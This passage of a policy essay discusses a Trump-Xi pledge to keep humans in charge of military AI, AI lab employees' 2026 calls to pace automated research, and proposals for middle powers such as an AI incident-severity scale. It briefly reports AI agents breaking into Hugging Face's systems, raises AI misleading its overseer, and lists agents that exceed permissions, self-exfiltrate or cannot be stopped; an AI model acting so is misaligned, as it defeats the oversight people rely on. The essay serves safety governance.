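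Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Bessent said the new agreement has "nothing to do with competition". That may be why it was possible, since neither government expects to lose its lead by keeping a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. It would also do little if an AI system misled the person overseeing it, or if that person approved every recommendation.

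The rivalry continued in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The talks have so far dealt more with confidence between the two governments than with restraint, and neither has agreed to build anything more slowly. An alert channel lets each government tell an accident from an attack, and may show it that the other has accidents too.

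### The companies' calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back joint work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, meaning AI research done increasingly by AI. Willison, a software developer and blogger, counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted to make a pause possible but did not call for one, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed. According to the statement's text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

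Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took its title from the game in which racing is always the better choice. If the signatories mean what they wrote, the companies are instead in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if the rest did. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties large enough to outweigh the gains from cheating, while in an assurance game reliable information about what the others are doing may be enough. Tools for checking this are roughly what the employees requested.

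Pachocki's later writing supports the second reading. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had also paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This unintended break-in gave the company good reason to raise its own estimate of q.

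Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed an American law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government stop dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

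The waiting period would be a form of pacing by one state. If American companies are more than three months ahead, it would shorten their lead without ending it, so a government focused on competitiveness might accept it. It would be much harder to defend if the lead shrank. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since the leading companies can afford assessments that a new firm cannot, but it does not explain why well over a thousand employees signed a statement that could slow their own employers.

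### What middle powers can do

Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore cannot control the pace of frontier AI development by themselves, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. They also cannot make the American and Chinese governments see AI the same way, but they may be able to help each judge what the other will do.

The incident channel is the most immediate opportunity, because nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a scale that rates nuclear events from 1 to 7, so that governments could describe accidents to one another in the same terms. Safety institutes in middle powers could draft a similar scale for AI, so that neither leading state would have to accept the other's definitions. It could have separate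 grades for an agent that exceeds its permissions, one that copies itself to an outside server, and one that its operators cannot stop.

Middle powers could also fund research on verification, which both sides need but neither would trust if the other controlled it. The Canadian workshop's organisers suggested preparing agreements that the leading powers could join later. If CFG is right that cooperation will follow a serious incident, governments will have little time to write a treaty after one, and a tested draft could be very useful.

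Foresight staff from GO-Science, Policy Horizons Canada, NISTEP and the Korean institutes could also write a shared set of scenarios with Chinese and American researchers, perhaps in Singapore. The most useful question would be which warning signs would lead each government to slow down, because the answers would show whether the governments hold similar estimates. Foresight reports usually carry a notice that they are not policy, which would let officials explore a joint slowdown without offering one.

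The middle powers also have some commercial leverage. They buy a great deal of AI, and could require the same safety tests of American and Chinese models. The Netherlands makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used in AI hardware. But a country that withholds equipment from China at Washington's request will find it harder to present itself to Beijing as a neutral tester.

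Their own ambitions may be a bigger obstacle. South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers, and Britain, which started the AI summits, sided with the United States at the one in Paris. Canada's new technology alliance with Germany is for like-minded countries. A government that tells its voters that speed is everything is poorly placed to persuade two larger rivals to slow down. It might begin by committing to the standards it proposes, including any that would cost its own companies sales.
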